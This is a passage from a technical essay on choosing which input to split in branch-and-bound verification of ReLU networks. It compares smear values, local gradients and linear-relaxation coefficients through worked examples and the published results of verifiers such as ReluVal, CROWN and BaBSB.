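The formula in Wang and colleagues' paper takes the absolute value of the gradient. The printed pseudocode multiplies the upper end of the gradient interval by the width, without taking an absolute value, and chooses the input with the largest result.

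The pseudocode omits absolute values, which matters when slopes are negative. Take the negated network −f on box A, where the slopes are exactly −1 for x and −2 for y. The pseudocode computes −1 × 2 = −2 for x and −2 × 4 = −8 for y. It picks x because −2 is larger, although x can move the output by only 2 and y can move it by 8. With absolute values, the scores would be 2 and 8, and it would pick y. The pseudocode also sets no starting value for the largest score found so far. If that value were 0, neither negative score would exceed it, and the procedure would return no input.

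Proving that f stays below 20 is the same task as proving that −f stays above −20, so an influence score should be the same whichever version the verifier receives. The smear value meets this requirement, but the score in the pseudocode depends on the version.

ReluVal separately handles inputs whose slope never changes sign, so a box on which every slope is negative may not reach the cutting step. But the problem can also arise when slopes have mixed signs. If two inputs have equal widths and interval gradients [−10, 1] and [−1, 2], the formula picks the first and the pseudocode picks the second. The released program may not make this error, since printed pseudocode often leaves out details. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the formula.

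### Monotonicity as a by-product

If an input's interval gradient does not contain both positive and negative values, the output is monotonic in that input. For any fixed values of the other inputs, the highest and lowest outputs therefore occur at the ends of the input's interval. ReluVal then replaces the interval with its two endpoints and does not need to split it.

On box A, both slopes are positive, so f is lowest at x = 4, y = 1 and highest at x = 6, y = 5. Evaluating the network at those two points gives the exact range [6, 16].

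On box B, both interval gradients contain positive and negative values, and the test correctly finds no monotonic inputs, since f falls and then rises as y increases. But the test can also miss inputs that are monotonic. Reflecting box B through the origin puts x in [−6, −4] and y in [−1, 5]. Both neurons are still unstable, and the interval gradients are again [−1, 2] and [−1, 3]. However, the only pattern with negative slopes, with the first neuron off and the second on, is now impossible. The function therefore never decreases in either input, and evaluating it at the lowest and highest corners would give its exact range, [0, 6]. The interval gradients are too loose for the test to detect this, so the verifier is left with bounds of [−1, 7].

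In Wang and colleagues' tests, monotonicity detection reduced running time by 17% but the average depth of the search tree by only 0.5%. Kearfott had found that slope signs help less on functions with kinks. When Kearfott fitted a line to four data points by least squares, a test that discards boxes on which the function only rises or only falls reduced the number of boxes from 256 to 152. The reduction was smaller for two error measures with kinks, from 194 to 180 for the sum of absolute errors and from 208 to 185 for the largest absolute error. The test made no difference on two other problems with kinks. One likely reason is that a slope interval that spans a kink often includes zero.

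### What the ablation compared

Wang and colleagues report that the smear rule reduced running time on ACAS Xu by 96%, which is the most direct evidence that the rule helps on a ReLU network. How strongly this result supports the score depends on the baseline, which the paper describes inconsistently. The baseline is cutting the inputs in sequence in the text describing the result, but the table caption refers to naive interval analysis. An earlier passage contrasts the rule with a random choice.

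None of these is the widest-interval rule. Cutting in sequence is a weak baseline, as the tests with SONIC showed, because it ignores both widths and slopes. A rule that used only widths might have produced much of the improvement. In the optimization experiments by Csendes and Ratz, which used the widest-interval rule as the baseline, the smear rule typically saved far less than 96%.

The paper's reported time saving of "up to" 96.04% is also hard to reconcile with the 10.85% reduction in average depth. If both figures described the same balanced tree, it would need about 43 levels and trillions of boxes. The time saving is probably the best result for any single property, while the depth reduction is an average over all of them. Wang and colleagues note that their trees are often unbalanced, so the average depth doesn't reliably indicate the number of boxes.

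In the same table, symbolic intervals reduced the average depth by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. This suggests that tighter bounds mattered much more than the choice of input. ReluVal was also about 200 times faster on average than Reluplex, an earlier verifier based on a constraint solver, but that speedup comes from the whole system, including its use of several processor cores.

Wang and colleagues also ran ReluVal on a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by at most 1, and 721 when each could change by up to 2. The pixels' intervals all started with the same width, so the first cut depended only on the gradient bounds. Wang and colleagues did not report results for other rules on these images.

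### Slopes measured from the centre

One variant replaces the interval gradient with the local gradient at the centre of the box. Every neuron is then either on or off, so the backward pass uses single numbers instead of intervals and can't include impossible activation patterns. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses this rule as the baseline for a score that accounts for the slack.

The local gradient takes less computation, but it gives no upper bound on influence. At the centre of the reflected box, x = −5 and y = 2, both neurons are off and the local gradient is zero for both inputs. However, changing y can move the output by 6 when x is −4. The smear values for this box are 4 for x and 18 for y. Both are too high, but y, the correct input to cut, has the larger value.

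A compromise based on Kearfott's rules still covers the whole box. For |z|, Kearfott gives a tighter interval that bounds only the slopes between the centre and other points. The same approach works for ReLU because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. In box B, the first neuron's input is 4 at the centre and ranges from −7 to 15. Its average slope from the centre to any other point lies in [4/11, 1], which is narrower than [0, 1]. For the second neuron, the interval is [3/4, 1]. A backward pass with these intervals gives [−0.27, 1.25] for x and [0.09, 2.25] for y, so the scores fall from 4 and 18 to 2.5 and 13.5.

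These scores still add up to at least the width of the true output range, but an individual score can be lower than its input's one-at-a-time range. For ReLU(x + y − 2) with x in [−1, 1] and y in [−3, 3], the average slope from the centre is at most 1/2, so x's score is 1. But when y is 3, varying x can change the output by 2. The intervals also can't replace the interval gradient in the monotonicity test. On box B, the interval for y is entirely positive even though f falls over part of y's range.

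### Two groups and one cut

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, adapted the smear value to checking whether a classifier's decision stays the same when only a protected attribute, such as gender, changes. Their program bounds the output separately for the two groups over the same ranges of the other inputs. If both output intervals lie on the same side of the decision threshold, the network is fair over those ranges. If the bounds are inconclusive, the program runs a backward pass for each group, averages the two interval gradients for each input, and multiplies the result by the width of that input's range.

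Their example is a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. For both groups, the interval gradients are [0.4, 0.6] for the interview score and [−0.16, 0.24] for experience. The smear values are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2, so the program splits the range of interview scores. It can then prove the network fair for scores of 4 and 5, which cover 40% of the pairs of applicants. The value of 2.4 is exact, because raising the score from 1 to 5 raises the output by 2.4 for a woman with five years of experience. The value of 1.2 is 50% too high, because experience alone never changes the output by more than 0.8.

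Averaging has a weakness that does not appear in this example, because the two groups have the same interval gradients. Suppose an input has a slope of 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The average is 0, so the program would rank that input last. But changing the input moves the two groups' outputs in opposite directions, which could make their decisions differ. Using the larger of the two smear values would avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues compare their program with other verifiers but not with other ways of choosing the cut, so their results do not show how much the averaged score contributes.

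They also suggest a way to extend the score to other activation functions. The extension treats a neuron as off below one threshold and on above another, even though the true slope may be neither 0 nor 1, so the resulting intervals may not contain the true gradient. This is safe for choosing cuts, because a poor choice only slows the proof, but it would not be safe for detecting monotonicity, where an incorrect interval could lead the verifier to skip part of the box and accept a false property.

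### From inputs to neurons

The backward pass produces an interval for every neuron on its way to the inputs, so a verifier can also use it to decide which neuron to split. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) did this in Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, which they presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. Neurify refines its bounds at unstable neurons, where the linear bounds are not exact. According to *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), it uses gradient information to decide which of these neurons to split first.

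In N, for example, the output's slopes with respect to the two neurons' values on box B are 1 and −1, and those values range over [0, 15] and [0, 7]. A neuron version of the smear value would multiply the size of each slope by the width of the neuron's range, giving 15 and 7, and so rank the first neuron higher. But the slopes come from the same backward pass, so they can include the same impossible patterns in the layers between the neuron and the output.

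More recent verifiers that cut inputs often don't use the interval gradient. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, describes one rule that cuts the widest interval and another that cuts the input to which the bound is most sensitive. Akinwande and colleagues explain that sensitivity scores typically use the coefficients of the linear bounds on the network. The verifier has already computed these coefficients for the current box, so the score needs no separate backward pass for the gradient.

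## Coefficients from linear relaxations

A linear relaxation bounds the network's output everywhere on the box with two linear functions of the inputs, one from below and one from above. Each function has a coefficient a_i for every input i, so |a_i| w_i is the largest change input i can make to that function's value.

### Two lines around one ReLU

Weighted sums are already linear, so only the unstable neurons need approximating. Let z be the value entering an unstable ReLU, with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. Over [l, u], the graph of ReLU(z) runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The tightest line above it is the chord between its two ends:

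ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × z − ul/(u − l)

The chord's slope lies between 0 and 1. Its distance from the ReLU is greatest at z = 0, where it equals the intercept.

Below the graph, no single line is the tightest everywhere. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid bound:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz

A slope of 0 is exact wherever the neuron is off, and a slope of 1 is exact wherever it is on. CROWN, the 2018 method on which α,β-CROWN builds, picks one of these two. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give its rule: α is 1 if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise. The rule minimizes the area between the two lines, which is

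(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at 0 or 1. DeepPoly, a closely related method, uses the same chord and also sets α to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the smaller area.

### From the neurons back to the inputs

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of ReLUs and the verifier wants a lower bound on it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes a backward pass that repeats two operations for each layer, from last to first:

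1. Replace each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its chord. The chord is needed there because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one.
2. Write each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and collect the terms, which gives a coefficient for each neuron in that layer.

When only the inputs remain, the result is

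f(x) ≥ a_1 x_1 + … + a_d x_d + b

The numerical lower bound on f is the minimum of the right-hand side over the box, which occurs at a corner. For an upper bound on f, the two lines swap roles.

The pass takes about as long as backpropagation and has the same structure, but uses the slope of a line where backpropagation uses a derivative. It also resembles ReluVal's backward pass, except that each unstable neuron contributes one number between 0 and 1 instead of the whole interval [0, 1]. If both passes use the same pre-activation bounds, every coefficient therefore lies inside the corresponding interval gradient, so the coefficient score cannot exceed the smear value.

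The pre-activation bounds l and u must be computed first, because they determine the chords. Interval arithmetic is a quick way to compute them. CROWN gets tighter bounds by running the backward pass once for every hidden neuron, treating that neuron as the output. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) warn in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that this step can easily become the bottleneck. The tightness of the bounds also affects the scores. If a looser method gave a neuron the bounds [−15, 15] instead of [−7, 15], the slope of its chord would fall from 0.68 to 0.5, even though the network had not changed.

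### Two bounds, two sets of scores

N's neurons receive 2x + 3y and x + y, which have bounds [−7, 15] and [−1, 7] on box B. The chords have slopes 15/22 and 7/8. CROWN's rule sets the lower slope to 1 for both neurons.

The first neuron has output weight 1 and the second has −1. The upper bound on f therefore combines the first neuron's chord with the second neuron's lower line:

f ≤ 15/22 × (2x + 3y) + 105/22 − (x + y) = 0.36x + 1.05y + 4.77

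The lower bound combines the first neuron's lower line with the second neuron's chord:

f ≥ (2x + 3y) − 7/8 × (x + y) − 7/8 = 1.125x + 2.125y − 0.875

With widths of 2 for x and 6 for y, the upper bound gives scores of 0.73 for x and 6.27 for y, and the lower bound gives 2.25 and 12.75. The output bounds are [−7, 8]. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is no tighter than the one from interval arithmetic and is below the true minimum of −2.

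The input y ranks first under both bounds, but by different margins, and in a larger network the two rankings could differ. Which bound to use depends on the property being verified. A verifier only needs the upper bound to prove that f stays below 20, so it makes sense to rank the inputs by that bound's coefficients. To prove that f stays above −10, it needs the lower bound. The smear value is the same for f and −f, so it gives the same ranking for both properties.

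An input's influence can exceed its coefficient score. Varying y alone can change the output by 10, but y's score from the upper bound is 6.27. For x, the corresponding numbers are 2 and 0.73.

### The free lower slope

CROWN's choice of 0 or 1 is only a default. Akinwande and colleagues note that verifiers can adjust the lower slopes by gradient methods to tighten the final bound, which makes it competitive with the bounds from linear programming. This is the α in α,β-CROWN. (The β refers to multipliers that account for neuron splits.)

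In N, the first neuron's lower slope affects only the lower bound on f, and the second neuron's lower slope affects only the upper bound. The table shows how the scores on box B change with these slopes.

| Bound on f | Lower slope | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of y | Score of x | Score of y | Value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | 0.36 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 6.27 | 8 |
| Upper | 0 | 1.36 | 2.05 | 2.73 | 12.27 | 15 |
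| Lower | 1 | 1.125 | 2.125 | 2.25 | 12.75 | −7 |
| Lower | 0 | −0.875 | −0.875 | 1.75 | 5.25 | −7 |
| Lower | 7/24 | −0.29 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | −2.63 |

The last row is the best lower bound this relaxation can give. It is much tighter than the other two, but its score for y is zero and it ranks x first.

As α varies, the value of the bound is piecewise linear, with breakpoints where an input's coefficient changes sign and the corner of the input box where the bound is lowest changes. Its maximum is either at an end of the range of α or at a breakpoint, where some input has a coefficient of exactly zero. Deeper networks also have breakpoints where a hidden neuron's coefficient changes sign, so the effect is less direct. But optimizing the slopes can still push an influential input's coefficient toward zero, because the bound is better when it doesn't depend on that input.

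The effect of the lower slope can also compound with depth. In the previous section's network, whose layers compute ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), the true influence is 2 at any depth, and the chords have slope 1/2. Each layer multiplies the coefficient by 1/2 if the lower slopes are 0, and by 3/2 if they are 1. After six layers, the score is 0.03 with lower slopes of 0 and 23 with lower slopes of 1. Lower slopes of 1/2 give the correct score of 2. The smear value is 128.

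### Parallel lines, symbolic intervals and zonotopes

Setting α to u/(u − l) makes the lower line parallel to the chord. Every neuron then contributes the same slope to both bounds, so the two linear functions have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants. For N on box B they are

0.49x + 1.17y − 0.875 ≤ f ≤ 0.49x + 1.17y + 4.77

The scores are 0.98 for x and 7.02 for y, and the output bounds are [−4.77, 8.88]. The lower bound is tighter than with CROWN's rule, and the upper bound is slightly looser.

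ReluVal's symbolic intervals are also linear bounds, but they are of little use for ranking inputs. On box B they reduce to the constants −7 and 15, so every coefficient is zero. The coefficients become uninformative exactly where the network is nonlinear, which helps explain why ReluVal computes a gradient separately. Its successor, Neurify, uses parallel lines as bounds instead of constants, so the inputs keep their coefficients.

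Zonotopes lead to the same numbers in a different notation. A zonotope describes a set of values by a centre plus multiples of symbols ε that each range over [−1, 1]. On box B, x is 5 + ε_1 and y is −2 + 3ε_2. The multipliers are called generator entries, and for an input the entry starts as half its width. Weighted sums act on the entries exactly. An unstable ReLU multiplies them by the slope of the chord, shifts the centre up by half the chord's intercept, and adds a new symbol with an entry of the same size to cover the space between the parallel lines. For N the result is

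f = 2.05 + 0.49ε_1 + 3.51ε_2 + 2.39ε_3 − 0.44ε_4

An input's generator entry is its coefficient times half the input's width, so doubling the first two entries gives the scores 0.98 and 7.02 again. The symbols ε_3 and ε_4 come from the two neurons and account for 5.65 of the total width of 13.65. A score that uses only the inputs' own entries omits this 5.65.

### The chord as an average slope

The slope of the chord has a simple interpretation. It equals

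(ReLU(u) − ReLU(l)) / (u − l)

which is the ReLU's average slope over its interval, or the share of the interval on which the neuron is on. This places it between the two kinds of gradient. The local gradient uses 0 or 1, whichever holds at the centre of the box, and the interval gradient keeps every value from 0 to 1.

| Box B | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient at the centre | 1 | 2 |
| Interval gradient | [−1, 2] | [−1, 3] |
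| Coefficient with parallel lines | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| True gradient averaged over the box | 0.49 | 1.21 |

The last row gives the average gradient over the box, with each of N's three linear pieces weighted by its share of the box (72%, 24% and 4%). The coefficients are close to these averages, but N has only two inputs and one hidden layer.

With many inputs, the agreement can fail even at a single neuron. The chord's slope weights every value of z between l and u equally, but a sum of many inputs is usually near the middle of its range. For example, if a ReLU's argument is the sum of 100 inputs, each in [−0.4, 0.6], its bounds are [−40, 60] and the chord has slope 0.6. But the neuron is on in more than 99.9% of the box, so its average slope there is almost 1.

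An accurate average slope can still miss influence because rises and falls cancel. For example, ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) equals |z|. On [−1, 1], the chord slopes of the two ReLU terms cancel, so the coefficient with parallel lines is zero, although the output changes by 1. The smear value for the same input is 2, which is too high but shows that the input matters.

### Looking ahead before cutting

Linear bounds can also be used to try out cuts before choosing one. Bunel and colleagues' BaBSB chooses the input whose worse half has the highest estimated lower bound. It estimates these bounds with a fast backward pass that bounds ReLUs with parallel lines, so each estimate takes one pass once the verifier has the pre-activation bounds. The verifier computes accurate bounds on the two halves, by linear programming, only after the input is chosen.

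On box B, the formula gives a lower bound of −4.77 before any cut. Cutting x gives −4.55 and −3.75 on the two halves, and cutting y gives −3.23 and 0. BaBSB compares −4.55 with −3.23 and picks y.

The look-ahead takes two estimates per input at every step. α,β-CROWN avoids this by reusing the coefficients of the lower bound it has just computed. The tutorial gives the rule for a property written as F(x) > 0. With the linear bound F(x) ≥ a_1 x_1 + … + a_d x_d + b, the verifier cuts the input with the largest

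|a_i| (u_i − l_i)

where [l_i, u_i] is the input's interval, so the second factor is the width w_i. The tutorial calls this rule "smart branching", which is also Bunel and colleagues' name for the look-ahead, and it calls cutting the longest edge "naive branching". If a property combines several conditions that must all hold, α,β-CROWN puts each on its list as a separate problem, so each can have its own ranking.

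The coefficient rule is equivalent to predicting the effect of each split while holding the linear function fixed. Under that assumption, halving input i's interval raises the bound on one half by |a_i| w_i / 2 and leaves the bound on the other half unchanged. The verifier actually recomputes the relaxation on each half, with narrower pre-activation bounds. The table compares the prediction with the actual result for the lower bound on N, which is −7 before the split with CROWN's rule.

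| Part of box B | Predicted lower bound | Recomputed lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| x in [4, 5] | −7 | −7 |
| x in [5, 6] | −5.88 | −5 |
| y in [−5, −2] | −7 | −4 |
| y in [−2, 1] | −0.63 | 0 |

The prediction is reasonable for the half whose bound improves more. The largest error is on the other half of the y cut, where the coefficients predict no change but the bound rises from −7 to −4. BaBSB ranks inputs by the worse half, where a fixed linear function predicts no improvement for any input. The two versions of smart branching therefore measure different things, although both choose y in this case.

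With optimized lower slopes, the coefficient rule picks x, because y's score is zero. Cutting x raises the lower bound on the worse half from −2.63 to −2.29, while cutting y raises it only to −2.40. Cutting x is therefore enough to prove that f stays above −2.3, and cutting y is not. So x is the better cut here, even though y has five times the one-at-a-time range. The rule was partly lucky, because y's zero score implied that cutting y would not improve the bound, yet the bound rises to 0 on the half with y in [−2, 1].

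CROWN is one of the methods that can give a looser bound on a smaller box, because it may use a different slope there. The coefficients computed on the larger box do not show whether this will happen. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU on [−3, 2], where CROWN uses a lower slope of 0 and gets a lower bound of 0. On the smaller interval [−1, 2], it uses a slope of 1 and gets a lower bound of −1. Halving [−3, 2] also loosens the bound, to −0.5 on the right half, [−0.5, 2].

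Zero coefficients may also prevent the search from finishing. Csendes and Ratz's guarantee for the smear rule does not apply here, because it relies on a bound on the slope. A relaxation coefficient is not such a bound, so it can be zero for an input that matters. One remedy is to raise very small coefficients to a minimum size, so that the search eventually cuts a neglected input because of its width. Another is to cut the longest edge from time to time.

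### Smart branching against the longest edge

Bunel and colleagues compared BaBSB with BaB, a verifier that always cuts the longest edge but is otherwise identical. Both computed all their bounds by linear programming on one processor core, with a limit of two hours per property. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB solved 98.4% within one hour. Reluplex, the best of the earlier verifiers they tested, solved 79.3% within two hours, and BaBSB reached that level about 100 times faster. Reluplex differs from BaBSB in more than the choice of cut, so only the comparison with BaB isolates the effect of that choice. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB examined about one tenth as many boxes as BaB.

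The look-ahead did not noticeably slow the verifier. BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per box, and BaB averaged 2.11. With five inputs, the look-ahead needs ten quick estimates, which is little work compared with the linear programs. In a verifier that bounds each box with a single backward pass, the same ten estimates would take most of the time. The coefficient score is therefore more attractive today than it would have been in BaBSB.

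The advantage did not hold on all of Bunel and colleagues' benchmarks. On a set of 500 collision-detection properties with six inputs, most solvers finished everything in about ten seconds, so a better ranking could save little time. On networks that classify 28-by-28-pixel images, BaBSB has to make 1,568 estimates for every cut. It solved some of the easy properties within 100 seconds but did much worse than a mixed-integer programming solver. A better ranking cannot help much when cutting inputs is the wrong approach. Both input-cutting methods came last on TwinStream, a set of 81 small synthetic networks whose neurons are strongly correlated within each layer.

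Boetius and colleagues ran a second comparison for a different task. Their verifier bounds the probability that a network makes a given decision when its inputs follow a known distribution. It cuts the input space into boxes, looks for those on which the decision is certain, and adds up their probabilities. They bound the output with CROWN but use plain interval arithmetic for the look-ahead. The score is the two-sided version of BaBSB mentioned at the start:

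max(L1, L2, −U1, −U2)

Here L1, U1 and L2, U2 are the interval bounds on the two halves. The score also uses the upper bounds because a box is settled once its output is certainly positive or certainly negative. On box B, the score is −6 for x and −4 for y, so this rule also cuts y.

The experiments tested three rules on the 18 problems of the FairSquare benchmark, which concern whether a network that predicts who has a high salary treats men and women similarly. The problems combine three networks, three input distributions and two definitions of fairness, and each had a time limit of 15 minutes.

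| Rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Longest edge | 8 of 18 |
| BaBSB variant | 18 of 18 |
| BaBSB variant, with the longest edge at every tenth level | 18 of 18 |

The longest-edge rule was nevertheless the fastest on four easy problems. The alternating rule was slightly slower than the pure BaBSB variant, but Boetius and colleagues prove that with it the verifier eventually settles every problem, apart from borderline cases. Their proof applies to any cutting rule that keeps returning to each input, so it also covers the longest-edge rule but not the BaBSB variant on its own. When interval bounds are very loose, several inputs can have the same score. Boetius and colleagues break such ties at random because the verifier might otherwise cut the same input repeatedly.

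On this benchmark, the choice of cut mattered more than the bounding method. Replacing CROWN with interval arithmetic reduced the number of solved problems from 18 to 14, while replacing the BaBSB variant with the longest-edge rule reduced it to 8. In Wang and colleagues' tests of ReluVal, tighter bounds mattered far more than the choice of input to cut. The FairSquare networks may explain the difference, since they have only one or two hidden neurons, which leaves little slack for better bounds to remove. Some of their inputs, such as age and capital gain, are also unbounded, so the longest-edge rule always picks one of these, however little it matters. The result is strong evidence against ranking inputs by width in such a setting, but weaker evidence about deep networks with normalized inputs.

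A better ranking was not enough to solve every problem in time. Boetius and colleagues also restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, which made most of the problems faster to solve, but all three rules ran out of time on one of them. The probability bounds for that problem converged very slowly, which Boetius and colleagues attribute to an intricate decision boundary in a region that the distribution makes likely.

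Both experiments tested look-ahead rules, which recompute the bounds for each possible cut. Neither tested the coefficient score that α,β-CROWN now uses, so they support it only indirectly. The tutorial reports no comparison of its own. According to the tutorial, its developers often prefer smart branching in practice, but smart branching does not always improve on cutting the longest edge. A poor cut also matters less than it did for BaBSB, because α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

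## What unstable neurons do to the scores

On N, almost every score ranked y first, and y was the more influential input. A function with three inputs separates the scores from each other and from the truth:

F = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b − 3.5) + ReLU(0.75c)

F is a network with inputs a in [−1, 1], b in [0, 4] and c in [0, 1], and one hidden layer of four neurons. The first two neurons add up to |a|, and the last is always on, so F = |a| + ReLU(b − 3.5) + 0.75c. Each term contains only one input, so the true influence is easy to find. Varying a changes the output by up to 1, b by up to 0.5, and c by up to 0.75.

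| | a | b | c | Top-ranked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time range | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | a |
| Width | 2 | 4 | 1 | b |
| Smear value | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | b |
| Local gradient at the centre times width | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | c |
| Upper relaxation coefficient times width | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | c |

None of the scores picks a. Two of them pick b, the least influential input.

For the smear value, the three unstable neurons have the mask [0, 1] and the fourth has [1, 1]. The backward pass gives

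G_a = [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]

G_b = [0, 1]

G_c = 0.75

and the widths 2, 4 and 1 turn these into 2, 4 and 0.75.

The centre of the box is a = 0, b = 2, c = 0.5. There, b's neuron receives −1.5 and is off, so b's gradient is 0. Both of a's neurons receive exactly 0, where a ReLU has no derivative, so the program must assign a slope s. The gradient for a is s − s, which is 0 for any s.

Just off the centre, at a = 0.01, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the gradient is 1 and the score is 2. At a = −0.01, the gradient is −1 and the score is again 2. The local score for a is therefore 0 or 2, never the correct value of 1. If a's interval were [−1, 1.02] instead of [−1, 1], its centre would be 0.01 and a would move from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

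For the upper relaxation, the chords are

ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1/2

ReLU(−a) ≤ −a/2 + 1/2

ReLU(b − 3.5) ≤ b/8

and adding them to 0.75c gives

F ≤ b/8 + 0.75c + 1

The two slopes for *a* cancel, so its coefficient is zero. The bound's highest value on the box is 2.25, the true maximum of F, so no valid upper bound could have a lower maximum. The constant 1 covers the whole effect of *a* on the output, but the score uses only the coefficients, so the score for *a* is zero.

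The lower bound is also exact if the lower slopes of the unstable neurons are 0, so a verifier with this relaxation would not need to cut the box. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 3.25]. Cutting input a reduces this to the true range, [0, 2.25], while cutting b or c leaves the combined bounds unchanged. So with interval arithmetic, the most influential input, a, is also the best one to cut.

### Where the errors come from

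The local gradient misses b's influence because b's neuron is off at the centre. The gradient is 0 over seven eighths of b's interval, and all of b's influence is in the remaining eighth, where the neuron is on. Methods that explain a network's output by its gradient have the same problem, known as saturation.

The two kinks in F coincide, which is rare in practice, but separating them does not necessarily fix the zero score for a. For example, the function ReLU(a − 0.1) + ReLU(−a − 0.1) is flat between −0.1 and 0.1, so its gradient at the centre is 0, although a can still change the output by 0.9. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, show that coinciding kinks can also make automatic differentiation return a wrong slope. They write the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A program that sets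 the ReLU's slope at 0 to 0 computes a derivative of 2 at x = 0. They prove that almost every ReLU network is free of this problem, because its kinks do not line up in this way.

The relaxation coefficient for a is also zero, but because the chord slopes of its two neurons cancel, as they did for |z| in the previous section.

The smear value is too high for a and b because the steepest slope does not hold across the whole interval. For a, the slope has size 1 everywhere but changes sign halfway, so the score is twice the true range. For b, the slope is 1 on only an eighth of the interval, so the score is eight times the true range. The interval gradients in F are otherwise exact, and no impossible activation pattern contributes to them.

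Treating the on and off states of different neurons as independent adds a separate error, as in the layers that compute ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The backward pass can even treat a single neuron as on in one path and off in another. Take

f = ReLU(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x))

with x in [1, 2] and y in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both inner neurons are always on, so f is simply ReLU(y), and x has no influence. The outer neuron is unstable, so the slopes with respect to the inner neurons are [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. Adding these gives [−1, 1] for x, while y gets [0, 1]. Both inputs have width 1, so x and y tie with a smear value of 1.

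The inputs to F don't interact, but in most networks they do. Consider ReLU(x + 10g − 10) with x and g in [0, 1]. When g is 1, x can change the output by 1. When g is below 0.9, x has no effect. The chord has slope 1/11, so the coefficient score for x is 0.09, while its smear value is 1. Moving x across its interval changes the output by 0.05 on average over all values of g. The coefficient is closer to this average influence, and the smear value equals x's worst-case influence. A proof has to cover the whole box, including the part where g is near 1, so worst-case influence is the relevant measure for a verifier.

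| Score | Can be near zero for an influential input | Can exceed the one-at-a-time range |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Yes, if the interval is narrow and the slope steep | Yes |
| Local gradient times width | Yes | Yes |
| Smear value | No | Yes |
| Relaxation coefficient times width | Yes | Yes |

The smear value is the only score that never underestimates the one-at-a-time range, so an input with a smear value of zero has no influence within the box. But it can still rank inputs wrongly if it overestimates some more than others. In F, the smear values are 2, 8 and 1 times the one-at-a-time ranges.

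### Exact scores and small boxes

All slope-based scores are exact when every neuron is stable. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* points out that every neuron is stable if and only if the box lies inside a single linear piece. A method that tracks linear expressions recognizes such a box, but interval arithmetic can still label some neurons unstable.

With exact bounds, the verifier can also determine whether the property holds on the box. The algorithm in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* checks for this case before splitting. The scores are therefore guaranteed to be exact only on boxes that the verifier no longer has to split.

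Shrinking the remaining boxes lowers the relative error only when the smaller box excludes kinks, because a neuron's slope interval is either [0, 1] or a single number. For example, on [−e, e] the function |a| has a smear value of 2e and a true range of e, so the score is twice the true range however small the box is.

That can take many cuts. A neuron in the first layer switches along a flat surface. Suppose the verifier divides each of d intervals into m equal parts. Along any diagonal row of boxes that leads in the direction in which the neuron's value rises with every input, the surface passes through at most one box. It can therefore cross up to

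m^d − (m − 1)^d

of the m^d boxes. With five inputs, the worst case is as follows.

| Parts per input | Boxes | Largest share in which the neuron is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 97% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 76% |
| 16 | 1,048,576 | 28% |

A neuron that depends on only one input does much better, because a single well-placed cut can make it stable in half the boxes.

The scores are therefore least reliable for the first cuts, when the boxes are large. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic to prove that F stays below 2.5. If it cuts a first, both halves have an upper bound of 2.25, and the proof takes 3 boxes, counting the original. The smear rule instead cuts b first. In the lower half, b's neuron is always off, so b's score drops to 0 and the rule cuts a next. In the upper half, a and b tie at 2. The proof takes 7 boxes if the verifier breaks the tie in favour of a and 11 if it picks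 b again.

After a useless first cut, the smear rule makes the right one, but it has to make it in both halves. With three useless cuts at the top of the tree, it could have to make the right cut eight times. The local gradient never picks a here. It keeps cutting c because the centre of a's interval stays at 0 and b's neuron stays off, so the bound on the last piece never falls below 3.25. The upper coefficient never picks a either, although a verifier that computes this relaxation would already have an exact bound.

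### Why exact influence is expensive

A verifier could avoid these errors by computing the true influence, but that is as hard as verifying the network. Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 Reluplex paper that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The one-at-a-time range is at least as hard to compute as the maximum of a network. Let f be any network and let K be a positive upper bound on it from interval arithmetic. Add an input t in [0, 1] and define

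h = ReLU(f(x) − K(1 − t))

At t = 0, h is always 0 because f never exceeds K. At t = 1, h equals ReLU(f(x)). So if f is positive anywhere, the one-at-a-time range of t equals the maximum of f. A program that could quickly compute exact influence could use this to find the maximum directly, without ranking inputs.

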